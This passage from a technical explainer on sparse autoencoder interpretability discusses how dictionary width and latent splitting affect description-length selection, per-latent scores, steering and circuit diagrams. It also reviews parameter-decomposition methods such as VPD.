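The best width is 49,152 if the error fills all 768 dimensions, but only 768 if the error fills half of them. The criterion gives a single width in either case, but that width depends on an assumption about the error that has nothing to do with concepts. A proper comparison would measure the error's distribution and tune L0 separately at each width.

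Description length can select one SAE from a given group once researchers have fixed the tolerance for reconstruction error, the precision of the activation strengths and the way of encoding the message. It doesn't establish that the chosen latents match the model's own units. A stricter tolerance may also favour a different width. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be set by how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions, which would at least connect it to what the model does. Their method requires training many SAEs, and they suggest adding description length to the training loss as future work.

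### Effects on scores, steering and circuits

Splitting affects any evaluation that scores one latent at a time. Suppose a single latent identifies a concept perfectly, for an F1 score of 1. If it splits into ten latents that each fire on a different tenth of its inputs, each has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so its F1 score is 0.18. A classifier that can use all ten recovers the full score. A low score for the best single latent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary has lost the concept.

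Averages over a whole dictionary can move in the other direction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, score latents from the model's weights, without running any text. One of their tests finds the tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes and checks whether they are similar in spelling and meaning, and whether the effect is concentrated on a few of them. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of latents passed on average. Suppose that 25 of a dictionary's 100 latents pass such a test, and four of those 25 each split into ten that also pass. The pass rate rises to 45%, although the dictionary covers the same concepts as before. A comparison between widths should therefore count families of split latents as well as individual latents.

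A large family of latents can also represent something of little importance. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which a standard SAE had 593 latents near one direction in which the activations varied a lot. An SAE trained to match the model's output and later activations had only two. Disrupting that direction after the first token hardly changed the model's output.

The evidence on how width affects probing is mixed. Shi and colleagues report that in models trained to play board games, wider dictionaries were better at identifying facts about the board, but the widths could not be told apart using scores that don't rely on known facts. Together with the decline in concept separation on SAEBench, this suggests that a wider dictionary may have a latent for more of the facts a researcher cares about but make any one concept harder to isolate.

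Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Steering with a child's direction is difficult because much of that direction is specific to the child. In a family of eleven children whose directions have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.2, only 27% of each direction's squared length lies along the family's average. Adding one child's direction would mostly push the model towards that child's topic. Adding all eleven would strengthen what they share, but the researcher first has to find them all.

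The same problem makes circuit diagrams, which show how latents influence one another, harder to read. Researchers often build these diagrams from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a layer's computation. Shi and colleagues describe an addition example in which a transcoder has a separate latent for each sum. The diagram then has many nodes for what a person might describe as one procedure, and the reader has to work out which nodes belong together. Researchers have proposed replacing such latents with simple linear operations that each apply to many inputs, but this work is preliminary.

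### Decomposing the weights

Another proposal is to decompose the model's weights, which stay the same for every input, instead of its activations. Shi and colleagues trace three versions of this idea. Attribution-based parameter decomposition seeks components that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and are needed only a few at a time. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the compute needed by using components that each read one direction and write one direction. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) adds a stricter test. For a given input, removing any combination of the components marked unimportant, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output.

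This test may discourage splitting. Suppose two components both respond to "the", one meant for topology and the other for physics. Their effects have to add up to the original weights' effect, so each might supply half of it. On a topology text, removing the physics component would then halve the effect of "the", which would fail the test. An SAE avoids this problem because its encoder, which components of a weight matrix lack, can turn off one latent and let another supply the whole effect.

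The main evidence comes from a language model with four layers and about 67 million parameters, of which VPD decomposed about 28 million. The decomposition started with between roughly 19,000 and 156,000 components, and about 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use in every case. In comparable transcoders, the number of latents in use rose with width. If this result holds for larger models, researchers would not have to choose the number of units, as long as they supplied enough.

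But a stable number doesn't make the components canonical. Two runs could end with the same number of components but divide the weights differently. The number may also depend on how strongly training discourages active components, just as the plateau that Bereska and colleagues found depended on the penalty weight. Each component reads and writes only one direction, so a mechanism that needs several directions has to be assembled from several components. The paper on the stochastic version left the method for grouping components to future work.

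The decomposition may also fail to meet its own standard. A search of 320 optimization steps found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically. All three methods assume that a model's mechanisms add up in its weights, which other researchers have questioned. The demonstrations so far are on models ten to a thousand times smaller than the Gemma 2 models with released SAEs.
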